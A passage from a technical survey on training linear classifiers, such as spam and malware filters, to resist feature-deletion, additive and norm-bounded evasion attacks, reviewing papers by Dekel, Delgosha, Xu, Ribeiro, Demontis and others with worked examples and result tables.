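Their opponent can delete different features from each example. This is too pessimistic when a sensor breaks or a word goes out of use, because the same feature then disappears from every example. If the opponent must delete the same features from every example, the problem is still convex but harder to solve, because his choices can no longer be worked out separately for each example. Globerson and Roweis could solve it only by trying every set of $K$ features, which is impractical at the values of around 10 that they often needed.

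### Features of unequal value

Counting deletions treats all features alike, although some are harder to remove or more important to protect. Dekel, Shamir and Xiao (2009), in *Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features*, give each feature a value $v_j$ and let the attacker delete any set whose total value is at most $N$. They write $V(J)$ for the total value of the features in a surviving set $J$, and $P$ for the total value of all features minus $N$, which is the least that can survive. With $m$ examples, their training problem is

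$$\begin{aligned}
\min_{w,b,\xi}\quad & \frac1m\sum_i\xi_i\\
\text{subject to}\quad & y_i\Bigl(b+\sum_{j\in J}w_jx_{ij}\Bigr)\ \ge\ \frac{V(J)}{P}-\xi_i\quad\text{for every permitted }J,\\
& \xi_i\ge0,\qquad |w_j|\le W .
\end{aligned}$$

The required margin grows with the value of the features the attacker leaves in place, so the classifier must be more confident when he deletes fewer features than he could. Deleting feature $j$ removes its contribution to the margin but also lowers the required margin by $v_j/P$, so the attacker gains only if that contribution exceeds $v_j/P$.

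Written out like this, the program needs more than 43 billion constraints for each example with 57 features of value 1 and ten deletions. Dekel and colleagues replace it with a linear program whose size grows with the number of examples times the number of features. The replacement is exact when every value is 0 or 1 and $N$ is a whole number. Otherwise the attacker faces a knapsack problem, in which he chooses the features whose deletion does the most damage within a limit on their total value. The smaller program also lets him delete a fraction of a feature, which can overstate the average loss by at most $W$ when the feature vectors have a length of at most 1.

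The cap $W$ on the largest weight replaces the SVM's penalty on squared weights. The SVM's penalty allows a large weight on one feature if the others are small, and training produces such weights when one feature is very informative. With the cap, once the weight on the best feature reaches $W$, any further margin has to come from the other features. In the four-feature example, with one deletion allowed, a cap of 1/3 forces a weight of 1/3 on each of the three weak features and allows anything from 1/9 to 1/3 on the strong one. Because the cap limits weights rather than contributions, it makes sense only if the features have similar scales.

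Dekel and colleagues isolated the effect in an experiment. They generated 1,000 examples with 20 features, flipped a fifth of the labels at random, and then added two more features, each an exact copy of the resulting label. They gave each copy a value of 10 and every other feature a value of 1, and set $N$ to 20, so the imagined attacker could delete both copies. The table gives test accuracy, and the last column is averaged over 100 repetitions.

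| Training | One copy deleted | Both copies deleted |
|---|---|---|
| SVM | 100% | 52.3% |
| Robust linear program | 100% | 78% |

The SVM had put nearly all its weight on the copies and was close to guessing without them. The robust classifier came within two percentage points of the best possible result, which was limited by noise in a fifth of the labels. It also seems to have lost nothing on unaltered data. It made no mistakes with only one copy present, and restoring the other can only help a classifier that gives it a positive weight. This case is unusually favourable because a second source of evidence was available and the designer knew which features to distrust.

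Their tests on real data also depend on such redundancy. They used tumour measurements with 10 features, Spambase with 57, and two sets of handwritten digits with 256 and 784 pixels. An attacker who knew the weights deleted the most damaging features until he had used up his budget. The robust classifiers did better than the SVM on all four datasets. They did no better than the method of Globerson and Roweis on the tumour data or Spambase, but clearly better on the digits, where neighbouring pixels carry much the same information.

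Part of that lead may come from how the classifiers were tested. When every pixel had a value of 1, even small budgets ruined all the classifiers on the larger set of digits. Dekel and colleagues therefore set the values according to how informative each feature was, and used the same values to limit the attack. They also trained their own classifiers with these values, whereas the method of Globerson and Roweis treats all features alike.

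They also let the attacker replace features with random noise instead of zeros. He chooses which features to corrupt but not what they become, and this makes a large difference. If the features lie between −1 and 1 and the noise has a mean of zero, then with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ the noise in $N$ features lowers the margin by less than

$$W\sqrt{2N\ln(1/\varepsilon)} .$$

For 100 features, a cap of 1 and a probability of 99%, that is about 30. An attacker who chose the values could lower the margin by 100, or by any amount if there were no range limit.

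### Replacing features with arbitrary values

Against an attacker who does choose the values, Delgosha and colleagues use a classifier that multiplies each feature by its weight as usual, but then discards the $K$ largest and the $K$ smallest products and adds only the rest. They call the result a truncated inner product. The idea comes from robust statistics, where a trimmed mean leaves out the extremes of a sample.

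Suppose a malicious message has seven products of 1.2, 1.1, 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, −0.2 and −0.4, which add up to 4.1. With $K=1$, the truncated classifier drops the largest and smallest, 1.2 and −0.4, and the score is 3.3. An attacker who replaces the first feature can turn its product into −1,000. The ordinary sum falls to −997.1, but the truncated classifier drops the −1,000 and the 1.1, so its score is 1.8, the same as it would be if the product were −1,000,000.

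This classifier is no longer linear. The terms it drops depend on the input, so no single set of weights describes it, and its boundary consists of pieces of many hyperplanes. The truncated score is still a piecewise linear function of the features, so Delgosha and colleagues cannot be right in general when they write that any piecewise linear classifier fails completely against such attacks.

The worst attack on this classifier is easy to find. Lowering a product never raises the truncated score, so the attacker makes $K$ products as low as he can. The classifier then discards those $K$ and the $K$ largest of the rest. He does the most harm when the discarded products were originally the $2K$ largest, which leaves the ordinary score minus their sum. In the example that is $4.1-1.2-1.1=1.8$.

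When an attacker changes $K$ features arbitrarily, the truncated classifier's worst-case score is exactly that of a linear classifier with the same weights after the worst deletion of $2K$ features. The quadratic program of Globerson and Roweis, with $2K$ in place of $K$, therefore also trains a truncated classifier against $K$ arbitrary changes.

### Budgets around the square root of the number of features

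Delgosha and colleagues ask how large $K$ can be before no classifier helps. In their simplest case, the $d$ features are independent with a standard deviation of 1, and their means are $1/\sqrt d$ in malicious examples and $-1/\sqrt d$ in legitimate ones. The best classifier for unaltered data is linear and has an error of 15.9%, whatever the number of features. They prove that, as $d$ grows, truncation keeps the error near 15.9% if $K$ is well below $\sqrt d$, and that no classifier, linear or not, can beat guessing if $K$ is well above $\sqrt d$. Here "well below" and "well above" mean by factors that grow with the logarithm of $d$.

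The square root comes from the size of the products. When the weights are $1/\sqrt d$, each product is typically about $1/\sqrt d$ in size, and the whole score averages 1. Changing $K$ features therefore moves the truncated score by roughly $K/\sqrt d$, times a factor that grows slowly with $d$.

The attacker looks at one feature at a time and considers changing it only if its value favours the correct label. He then keeps the value with a probability equal to its density under the wrong class divided by its density under the correct class, and otherwise replaces it with a random number between −1 and 1. Afterwards the feature has the same distribution in both classes, so it carries no information about the label. Because the two original distributions overlap so much, the chance that he changes a given feature is only about $0.8/\sqrt d$, and he changes about $0.8\sqrt d$ features on average.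 With 10,000 features, that is about 80 changes to erase all the information about the label. He needs no more than that if he can alter only malicious examples and has to make them look legitimate.

At realistic sizes, truncation fails well before that point. The table gives values of the formula for the worst attack, computed for 10,000 such features when the classifier and the attacker have the same $K$.

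| Features changed | Error under the worst attack |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16% |
| 1 | 18% |
| 5 | 25% |
| 10 | 36% |
| 17 | 51% |

On unaltered data the discarded products nearly cancel, so the error stays at about 16% in every row. The classifier compares well with a linear one, which a single change defeats, but 17 changes are still far fewer than $\sqrt d=100$. The published guarantee is weaker than the classifier's actual performance, since it ensures an error below 50% against a single change only when there are about 30,000 of these features.

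*Binary Classification Under ℓ0 Attacks for General Noise Distribution* (Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani, 2022) extends the threshold to many other noise distributions. Its classifier truncates a sum of log-likelihood ratios, which measure how much more probable each value is in one class than in the other. When the budget is below the threshold, the error again approaches the lowest error possible without an attack, so robustness does not reduce clean accuracy in the limit.

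That depends on many features of equal strength. When a few are much stronger, the attacker can concentrate on them, and Delgosha and colleagues remove vulnerable features before truncating, a step they call filtration. In one of their examples the features come in blocks, each with twice as many features as the last and the same total information. The best achievable error then rises gradually with the budget. At a budget of $d^{1/4}$ the designer should discard the blocks that hold half of the information, and the error is about 24% in the limit, with or without an attack. (Their printed formula would give 31%, but it omits a square root that their general result requires.)

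Another of their examples overstates the need for filtration. One feature has a mean of $d^{-1/3}$, while the others have means of about $d^{-1/2}$. They conclude that keeping the strong feature lowers the tolerable budget from about $\sqrt d$ to about $d^{1/3}$. But their bound multiplies the budget by the largest product, as if the attacker could remove that product many times. The attacker removes the $2K$ largest products, and only one of them comes from the strong feature. That product shrinks to zero as $d$ grows, so the designer can safely keep the feature.

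### Truncated classifiers trained on data

These results assume that the designer knows the distribution of the features. Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2024), in *Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training for ℓ0-Bounded Adversarial Attacks*, drop that assumption. They prove that, for any distribution, if training finds the weights with the fewest errors under attack on the training examples, the error under attack on new examples approaches that of the best truncated classifier as the number of training examples grows. The number of examples their bound requires grows roughly with $d$ times $K$, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is a lot of data when there are thousands of features. The result also assumes that training minimises the number of errors exactly, which is much harder than minimising the hinge loss.

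The tests on real data used neural networks. In *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks*, Beliaev, Hassani and colleagues (2022) truncated the sums in the first layer of a network for handwritten digits (MNIST) and the input to the first layer of a larger network for colour photographs (CIFAR), with $K=10$ in both. They trained all the networks on images altered by an attack that searches at random for pixels to change. The table gives accuracy when the attack was allowed 5,000 attempts per image.

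| Data | Truncation | Clean | 3 pixels changed | 8 pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | none | 98.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Digits | $K=10$ | 98.7% | 93.0% | 58.8% |
| Photographs | none | 87.7% | 39.7% | 26.4% |
| Photographs | $K=10$ | 87.3% | 67.8% | 53.1% |

Adding truncation to the training barely lowered clean accuracy. The training itself lowered it a little compared with ordinary networks, which reached 99.3% on the digits and about 91% on the photographs. The accuracies under attack are upper limits, since an attacker who makes more attempts succeeds more often. On the digits with five pixels changed, accuracy fell from 93.6% after 300 attempts to 81.8% after 5,000.

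Beliaev and colleagues let the attacker set pixels to values up to 100 times the normal range, which no real image contains. They also used a second attack to measure how many pixels had to change to fool a network on the typical digit. Without truncation, the attack needed one pixel when values could reach 100 times the normal range and 13 when they had to stay within it. With truncation, it needed 17 and 21 pixels, respectively. Checking that every pixel value is possible before classifying an image therefore provides much of the protection, and a designer who can do this has less need of truncation. Such a check is harder to justify for word counts, which have no natural maximum.

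### Attackers who can only add

Some attackers can add content freely but cannot remove any. For example, a malware author can add unused code to a working program more easily than he can remove the harmful parts. If each feature counts how often a piece of content appears, an attacker who can only add content can change $x$ into any $x'$ with $x'_j\ge x_j$ for all $j$.

If every weight is zero or more, an attacker who can only add content cannot lower the score. If any weight is negative, he can lower the score without limit by adding more of that feature. Minimax training against him is therefore the ordinary SVM problem with the added constraint $w_j\ge0$ for every feature. Fleshman and colleagues and Incer and colleagues proposed defences of this kind in 2018. Microsoft has used monotonic models, whose score never falls as content is added, to detect malware.

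Such a classifier catches the same malicious examples before and after the attack, so its attacked accuracy equals its clean accuracy however much the attacker adds. Its only disadvantage is lower clean accuracy, because it has to ignore all signs of legitimacy. With one sign of malice and one equally strong sign of legitimacy, independent and normally distributed with class means two standard deviations apart, a classifier that uses both has an error of 7.9%, while one that uses only the sign of malice has an error of 15.9%.

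Training also loses features that carry no information about the class by themselves but correct another feature, like the message length in the earlier example, which needed a negative weight. But a designer can sometimes keep a sign of legitimacy by reversing it. For example, the absence of a valid signature can be a feature with a positive weight, and the protection holds as long as the attacker cannot forge a signature.

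The guarantee applies to word counts but not to shares of the message, which Spambase uses. A spammer can halve the percentage of "free" by doubling the length of the message with words the filter does not track. The score then falls even if every weight is positive. Scaling feature vectors to a length of 1, as in the webspam data, causes the same problem.

Requiring non-negative weights also doesn't protect against removal, since a spammer can lower his score by replacing "free" with a misspelling. The designer can both require non-negative weights and subtract the $K$ largest contributions from each malicious example's score. This prepares the filter for a spammer who can add any words but remove or disguise only $K$. The training problem is still a convex quadratic program.

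### Features an attack has to keep

Some features are hard for an attacker to remove because the attack would not work without them. Spam that sells something, for example, needs a link or some other way for the reader to respond. Tong and colleagues (2019) build on such features.

If the attacker has to keep some features but can change all the others without limit, the opening argument applies to the others. Any weight on them leads to an infinite loss, so the best linear classifier is an SVM that uses only the features he has to keep. Its clean and attacked accuracy are again equal, and both depend on how much of the information those features hold. For example, if independent, normally distributed features together allow an error of 1%, and the ones he has to keep hold half of the information, the error with those alone is 5%.

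This may be a minor drawback for a spam filter that faces constant attacks, but it protects the filter only if the designer has correctly chosen features that the attacker can't change. If the attacker can change even one of them, the original problem returns, and each feature is likely to have more weight when the classifier uses fewer of them. The value the filter measures has to stay fixed, because the attacker may also keep the content and hide it from the filter, for example by putting a phone number in an image.

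A less drastic option is to use the free-range model with $C_{f,j}=0$ for the features the attacker has to keep and a moderate value for the rest. The classifier then still uses some of the evidence in the changeable features. An attacker with no limits can defeat it, as they can any linear classifier that gives those features weight.

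## Attackers who may change every feature a little

Many small changes can do as much damage as one large change, such as a spammer inserting the same word hundreds of times, and they are harder to notice. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, trained a linear classifier (logistic regression) to tell handwritten threes from sevens, with pixel values between 0 and 1. It misclassified 1.6% of unaltered images. When they changed every pixel by 0.25 in the direction that most increased the classifier's error, it misclassified 99%.

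With $n$ features and weights of average size $m$, changing each feature by $\varepsilon$ can shift the score by a total of $\varepsilon mn$. For an image with 784 pixels and $\varepsilon=0.25$, the score can shift by $196m$.

### The worst-case loss

Suppose the attacker can add any change $d$ whose size, measured by some norm, is at most $\varepsilon$. The most he can lower the score of a malicious example is $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, where

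$$\|w\|_*=\max_{\|d\|\le1} w\cdot d$$

is the dual norm of the weights. If he can make a change $d$, he can also make the change $-d$, so he can raise the score of a legitimate example by the same amount. The worst-case hinge loss is therefore

$$[\,1-y(w\cdot x+b)+\varepsilon\|w\|_*\,]_+ .$$

*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) proves the corresponding formula for convex losses in general. The largest shift the attacker can cause in the score is the same for every example, whereas in the free-range and restrained models it depends on where the example lies.

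The dual norm depends on how the designer measures the size of the attacker's change. If he caps the change to each feature, the attacker changes all of them by $\varepsilon$, and the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights. If he caps the Euclidean length of the change, the attacker moves the example along the weight vector, and the dual norm is the length of that vector. If he caps the total change, the attacker puts all of it into the feature with the largest absolute weight, and the dual norm is that absolute weight.

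The table applies a cap of 1 to the invented filter, with weights of 1 for "free" and −0.5 for "meeting". The message contains "free" twice and "meeting" once, so it starts with a score of 0.5 and a loss of 0.5.

| What the cap limits | Dual norm of the weights | Most damaging message ("free", "meeting") | Score | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change to each feature | 1.5 | (1, 2) | −1 | 2 |
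| Euclidean length | 1.12 | (1.11, 1.45) | −0.62 | 1.62 |
| Total change | 1 | (1, 1) | −0.5 | 1.5 |

The same value of $\varepsilon$ allows attacks of different strength under different norms. With the 57 features of Spambase, changing each feature by 1 gives a Euclidean length of 7.5 and a total change of 57, so the designer has to choose $\varepsilon$ separately for each norm. The norms also don't account for the features' ranges, so the attacker can remove a word from a message that doesn't contain it. This exaggerates the danger when most counts are zero.

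If the attacker can alter only malicious examples, the extra term appears only in their losses. This affects the threshold more than the weights. Write the offset as $b=b'+\tfrac12\varepsilon\|w\|_*$. The losses then become

$$[\,1-y(w\cdot x+b')+\tfrac12\varepsilon\|w\|_*\,]_+$$

for both classes, which is the problem for an attacker who can alter either class by $\varepsilon/2$. Training therefore finds the same weights for both attackers. Against the one who alters only malicious examples, it also raises the offset by $\tfrac12\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, so the classifier flags more inputs.

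### Few features or even weights

Suppose two features have the values 2 and 1 in every malicious example and −2 and −1 in every legitimate one. To score them 1 and −1, the weights must satisfy $2w_1+w_2=1$. The weights with the smallest sum of absolute values are $(0.5,\,0)$, because a unit of weight on the first feature changes the score twice as much as a unit on the second. The shortest weight vector is $(0.4,\,0.2)$. The largest weight is smallest at $(1/3,\,1/3)$, because the second weight can rise to equal the first without increasing the largest weight.

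Training with a cap on the change to each feature therefore produces a classifier that uses few features, while a cap on the total change produces even weights. Training against deletion instead evens out the contributions $w_jx_j$, so stronger features get smaller weights.

When the classes overlap, training against an attacker who can change each feature by at most $\varepsilon$ also removes features whose class means are close together. If the attacker alters only malicious examples, a feature stops helping on average once $\varepsilon$ exceeds the gap between its class means. In the earlier two-word example, the average spam message uses "free" three times and the average legitimate one uses "meeting" twice, so the classifier drops "meeting" at about $\varepsilon=2$ and "free" at about $\varepsilon=3$.

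A similar limit holds for the other norms. With class means $\mu$ and $t$, the lower bound on the average losses for the free-range attacker becomes $2+(\varepsilon-\|\mu-t\|)\,\|w\|_*$. Once $\varepsilon$ reaches the distance between the means, no weights do better than the constant classifier. For the two-word example, that distance is 3 with a cap on each feature, 3.6 with a cap on Euclidean length and 5 with a cap on the total change. Ribeiro and colleagues derive the value of $\varepsilon$ at which the weights become zero in linear regression. For labels of 1 and −1 and classes of equal size, their formula gives half the distance between the means, because their attacker alters both classes.

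### When a robust SVM is a regularised SVM

The dual norm resembles the penalty on large weights that every SVM already has. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that the two are the same for an attacker with a single budget for the whole training set. He can divide his changes among the examples as he likes, provided their sizes add up to at most $c$. If no linear classifier separates the training data, then for any weights and offset

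$$\max_{\sum_i\|d_i\|\le c}\ \sum_i[\,1-y_i(w\cdot(x_i+d_i)+b)\,]_+=\sum_i[\,1-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\,]_+ + c\,\|w\|_* .$$

Changing an example by an amount $c_i$ raises its loss by at most $c_i\|w\|_*$, so an attack with total budget $c$ adds at most $c\|w\|_*$. The attacker can reach this maximum by using the entire budget on one misclassified example, because its loss starts rising immediately. If the example were safely on the right side, part of the budget would be used up before its loss rose at all. The theorem therefore requires data that no linear classifier separates, so that there is always a misclassified example.

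With the Euclidean norm, the right-hand side is the objective of an SVM that penalises $\|w\|$ instead of $\tfrac12\|w\|^2$. The two penalties give the same classifiers if the designer adjusts the constant. An ordinary SVM is therefore already trained against a worst case, though one with a shared budget.

The two problems differ if a boundary separates the classes with every example more than $c$ away from it. Robust training can then scale up the weights until even the worst attack causes no loss, while the regularised SVM still penalises large weights. This matters for SVMs with a Gaussian kernel, which can always separate the training data. For these SVMs, the regularised objective is only an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

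The shared budget matters more for evasion. Spammers edit their own messages, and a large change by one doesn't reduce how much another can change. If each of 1,000 messages can change by $c$, the changes can add up to $1{,}000c$. Xu and colleagues consider a separate budget for each example overly conservative. That is probably right for random noise but not for evasion, so the theorem doesn't show that an ordinary SVM is safe from evasion.

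One suggested way to choose the norm is to split the training data in half, treat one half as a disturbed copy of the other, and measure the direction and size of the differences. This would capture ordinary variation in the data but not the changes an attacker would make.

### A penalty inside the loss

When each example has its own budget, the dual norm is inside each hinge loss, so it has no effect on an example for which $y(w\cdot x+b)$ is at least $1+\varepsilon\|w\|_*$. For the invented filter, with a cap of 1 on the change to each feature, this threshold is 2.5. The spam message that scores 3 therefore adds nothing to the loss, and it would still add nothing if the weights were slightly larger.

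The penalty acts only through the examples whose worst-case loss is above zero, so its strength is $\varepsilon$ times the number of those examples. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, it is as strong as an outside penalty of $c=20$ when there are 200 such examples, and of $c=5$ when there are 50.

Goodfellow and colleagues described the same effect for logistic regression, where the worst-case loss is

$$\log\bigl(1+e^{-y(w\cdot x+b)+\varepsilon\|w\|_1}\bigr)$$

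and the penalty fades gradually as the score becomes safer. (Their printed formula also multiplies the penalty by the label, which would reward large weights for examples labelled −1.) They regard an ordinary penalty on the sum of the weights as more pessimistic than adversarial training because it never switches off. But they warn that when a model already fits the data poorly, adversarial training makes the fit worse.

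*Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) replies that an outside penalty doesn't need to switch off if the designer tunes its strength carefully. For the hinge loss, a short calculation supports this. Suppose the designer drops the separate term $\tfrac12\|w\|^2$ and the attacker can alter both classes. Dividing the weights and offset by $1+\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ leaves the decision boundary where it is. With $\hat w$ and $\hat b$ for the results, the total worst-case loss is

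$$\frac{\sum_i[\,1-y_i(\hat w\cdot x_i+\hat b)\,]_+}{1-\varepsilon\|\hat w\|_*} .$$

Let $v$ be the lowest value this can take. Multiplying out gives

$$\sum_i[\,1-y_i(\hat w\cdot x_i+\hat b)\,]_+ +\varepsilon v\,\|\hat w\|_*\ \ge\ v ,$$

with equality for the classifiers that minimise the worst-case loss. As long as $v$ is above zero, adversarial training therefore finds the same boundary as a regularised SVM with $c=\varepsilon v$.

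A designer could also find that boundary by tuning $c$, but adversarial training sets $c$ automatically. When the classes overlap heavily, $v$ and the penalty are both large, but the penalty almost disappears when the classes are nearly separable even under attack.

Regression works similarly, except that the penalty doesn't switch off. Ribeiro and colleagues show that the worst-case squared error of an example is

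$$\bigl(|y-w\cdot x|+\varepsilon\|w\|_*\bigr)^2 ,$$

so even an example that the model fits exactly adds $\varepsilon^2\|w\|_*^2$. They compared this with the lasso, which adds a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights to the squared error. On data from 442 diabetes patients with ten variables, training with a cap on the change to each feature gave almost the same weights as the lasso. A cap on Euclidean length gave results similar to ridge regression, which penalises the squared length of the weights, except that the weights reached exactly zero at a finite $\varepsilon$.

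The best strength for the lasso penalty depends on how noisy the data are, which the designer usually doesn't know. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that the designer can choose $\varepsilon$ without knowing the noise level and get a similar guarantee on the prediction error. Noise enlarges the errors $|y-w\cdot x|$, which multiply the penalty when the square is expanded. The factor $v$ likewise multiplies the penalty in the hinge-loss calculation.

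Their later paper, *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2024), makes such training practical for large problems. For classification, they replace the dual norm inside the loss with a separate variable that must be at least as large as the norm. This makes the objective smooth, so gradient steps followed by a projection solve the problem quickly. For regression, they solve a series of reweighted ridge regressions. On genetic data from 504 lines of wheat, the regression method took less than five minutes, while a general-purpose convex solver had not finished after a day. With a default $\varepsilon$, the model explained 35% of the variance, compared with 38% for a lasso tuned by cross-validation.

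*Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to kernel methods, which fit a linear model in a feature space computed from the inputs and so can represent curved functions. Finding the worst change to the inputs is hard for such functions, so the attacker instead moves the example in the feature space, up to a radius $\delta$. This gives a loss of $(|y-f(x)|+\delta\|f\|)^2$. For a suitable radius, it is an upper bound on the loss that changes to the inputs can cause.

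The table gives results on the Abalone benchmark as $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average.

| Training | No attack | Euclidean length at most 0.1 | Each input changed by at most 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression, tuned | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Attacks on inputs, capped length | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.14 |
| Attacks in feature space, default radius | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
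| Attacks in feature space, radius 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The default radius improved resistance to attack without reducing accuracy on unaltered data, but the larger radius greatly reduced that accuracy. Training directly against changes to the inputs barely helped. Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that the feature-space problem is easier to optimise. They report results for regression and leave the extension to classification for future work.

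### Matching the penalty to the attacker

If the dual norm describes the damage, the best penalty should depend on the attack. Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, tested this with linear SVMs that differed only in the penalty outside the hinge loss. Three SVMs penalised the squared Euclidean length of the weights, their sum, or the largest one. The fourth used the elastic net, which combines the sum with the squared length, and the fifth used a new "octagonal" penalty,

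$$(1-\rho)\|w\|_1+\rho\|w\|_\infty ,$$

which combines the sum with the largest weight.

The spam data came from a 2007 collection of about 25,000 legitimate and 50,000 spam emails. The 200 features recorded whether a message contained certain words, and the attacker could add or remove a limited number of them. The other main data set contained about 5,500 legitimate and 6,000 malicious PDF files, with counts of 114 keywords. Here the attacker could only add keywords, up to the highest count in the training data. In both cases, the attacker knew the classifier's weights. For each data set, the researchers drew 500 legitimate and 500 malicious examples, trained on half and attacked the malicious examples in the other half. They repeated this five times.

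They measured how well each SVM ranked malicious examples above legitimate ones at false-alarm rates of up to 10%. As the theory predicts, the SVM that penalised the largest weight was the one whose ranking worsened the least as the attacker changed more features. The octagonal SVM was also reasonably secure, and it had many more weights at zero.

Its penalty is a sum of two dual norms, so it also represents the damage from an attacker who can make both kinds of change, here up to $(1-\rho)c$ on every feature and a further total of $\rho c$ on any features he chooses. Suppose four features have the values 4, 3, 2 and 1 in malicious examples and the opposite values in legitimate ones. With $\rho=0.5$, the weights that score these examples 1 and −1 with the smallest penalty are 1/7 for each of the two strongest features and 0 for the others. This shows how such a classifier can be sparse without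 relying on a single feature.

The researchers also altered an image of a nine until the SVMs classified it as an eight. When they capped the total change at 2,000 grey levels, the SVMs that penalised the largest weight or used the octagonal penalty were the most robust. When they capped the Euclidean length of the change at 250, the standard and elastic-net SVMs did better. These results also fit the theory, but they come from only one image.

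Two aspects of the experiment weaken the result. When choosing the settings for each SVM, the researchers rewarded evenly spread weights and zero weights as well as accuracy, so the comparison isn't purely between penalties. They also didn't test the predicted advantage of penalising the sum of the weights, because they included no attacker with a cap on each feature.

They measure evenness as $\|w\|_1/(n\|w\|_\infty)$, where $n$ is the number of features. This is 1 when all weights have the same size and 0.75 for the invented spam filter. On the PDF data, the octagonal SVM was more secure than the standard one but had less even weights. Demontis and colleagues explain that the measure assumes an attacker can both add and remove keywords. Against an attacker who can only add them, only the negative weights matter.

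Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, tested a cap on each feature, but with sparsity in the step before the classifier. They reduced each image to between 100 and 200 components, which they passed to a small neural network. Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) computes each component from all the pixels, while the sparse version uses only about 5% of them. They compared the two methods on handwritten digits and on greyscale images of aeroplanes and frogs. On the digits, when a one-step attack changed each pixel by up to 0.1, accuracy fell below 80% with ordinary PCA and stayed above 95% with sparse PCA. At 0.2, accuracy was close to chance with ordinary PCA and about 70% with sparse PCA. When the cap was on the Euclidean length of the change instead, sparse PCA had a smaller advantage, especially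 on the digits.

Their explanation starts from the fact that a linear classifier withstands any change smaller than

$$\frac{y(w\cdot x+b)}{\|w\|_*},$$

where $w$ is the overall weight on each pixel. They argue that sparse components reduce the dual norm. As they point out, this helps only if the scores don't shrink as well. There is also a gap in the argument. Many sparse components together can still use every pixel, and every component has length 1 in both methods. Their bound for Euclidean attacks therefore can't be smaller for sparse PCA than for ordinary PCA, whose components are at right angles. The experiments support sparsity against small changes to every pixel better than this theory does, and they include no attack that changes a few pixels heavily.

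A penalty outside the loss can still matter when training already accounts for the attack. In *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) calculate the errors of linear classifiers trained this way on normally distributed data, as the numbers of examples and features grow in proportion. They find that using the dual norm of the attack for the penalty can considerably improve both clean and attacked accuracy. The choice of norm matters more when attacks are stronger and data are scarcer.

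### Assuming the wrong norm

A case with 100 features shows how much a mismatch can reduce robustness. In malicious examples, the first feature has the value 2 and the other 99 have the value 1. In legitimate examples, these values are −2 and −1. Each row of the table uses the weights that are smallest by one of the three measures among those that score the classes 1 and −1. Each entry gives the size of attack that brings the score to zero.

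| Penalty on the weights | Change to each feature | Euclidean length | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the weights | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Euclidean length | 1.02 | 10.15 | 51.5 |
| Largest weight | 1.01 | 10.1 | 101 |

Penalising the sum of the weights puts all the weight on the first feature. The classifier can then withstand a change of 2 to every feature, up from 1.01 with even weights. But an attacker who alters a few features heavily needs only to reduce the first feature from 2 to 0. With even weights, the same attacker would need a total change of 101, and would have to alter at least 34 features if each had to stay between −2 and 2.

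The opposite mistake, assuming a concentrated attack when the attacker changes every feature a little, does less harm here but can do more in other cases. In examples of this kind, it divides the change to each feature that the classifier can withstand by the ratio of the largest feature value to the average. Assuming small changes to every feature when the attacker concentrates on a few divides the total change the classifier can withstand by the ratio of the sum of the feature values to the largest value. These ratios are 1.98 and 50.5 in the table, and their product always equals the number of features. If the first feature had the value 50 instead of 2, they would be about 34 and 3, and even weights would be the more harmful mistake.

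The Euclidean penalty of an ordinary SVM doesn't prevent this problem. For $n$ features, the sum of the absolute weights can be up to $\sqrt n$ times their Euclidean length, or 28 times for an image with 784 pixels, so the sum can be large even when the Euclidean length is small. Ribeiro and colleagues find the same factor in a bound for linear regression models that fit the training data exactly with the shortest possible weight vector. Adding features can make such a model less robust when the attacker can change every feature by a fixed amount.

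## Clean accuracy when the data distribution is known

Zhou and colleagues trained their spam filters on small samples, so some errors came from the assumed attacker and some from the lack of data. We can isolate the effect of the assumed attacker by supposing that the designer knows the exact distribution of both classes.

The usual test case has two normally distributed (Gaussian) classes of equal size. The features have the means $\mu$ in malicious examples and $-\mu$ in legitimate ones. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the same for both classes, gives the variance of each feature within a class and how the features vary together. A linear classifier with no offset then has a clean accuracy of

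$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. The numerator is half the distance between the two classes' average scores, and the denominator is the spread of the scores. The best weights are $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, known as Fisher's linear discriminant. If the features are independent, each weight is the feature's mean divided by its variance.

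### The best weights under attack

Now let an attacker change any example, in either class, by an amount of size at most $\varepsilon$. The numerator falls by $\varepsilon$ times the dual norm of the weights. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, worked out the highest accuracy that any classifier can still reach, and Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, restated the result in a simpler form. The designer first finds the permitted change $z$ that brings the malicious mean closest to zero, with distance measured relative to the noise:

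$$z=\arg\min_{\|z\|\le\varepsilon}\ (\mu-z)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\mu-z),\qquad w=\Sigma^{-1}(\mu-z).$$

The attacked accuracy is then $\Phi\bigl(\sqrt{(\mu-z)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\mu-z)}\bigr)$.

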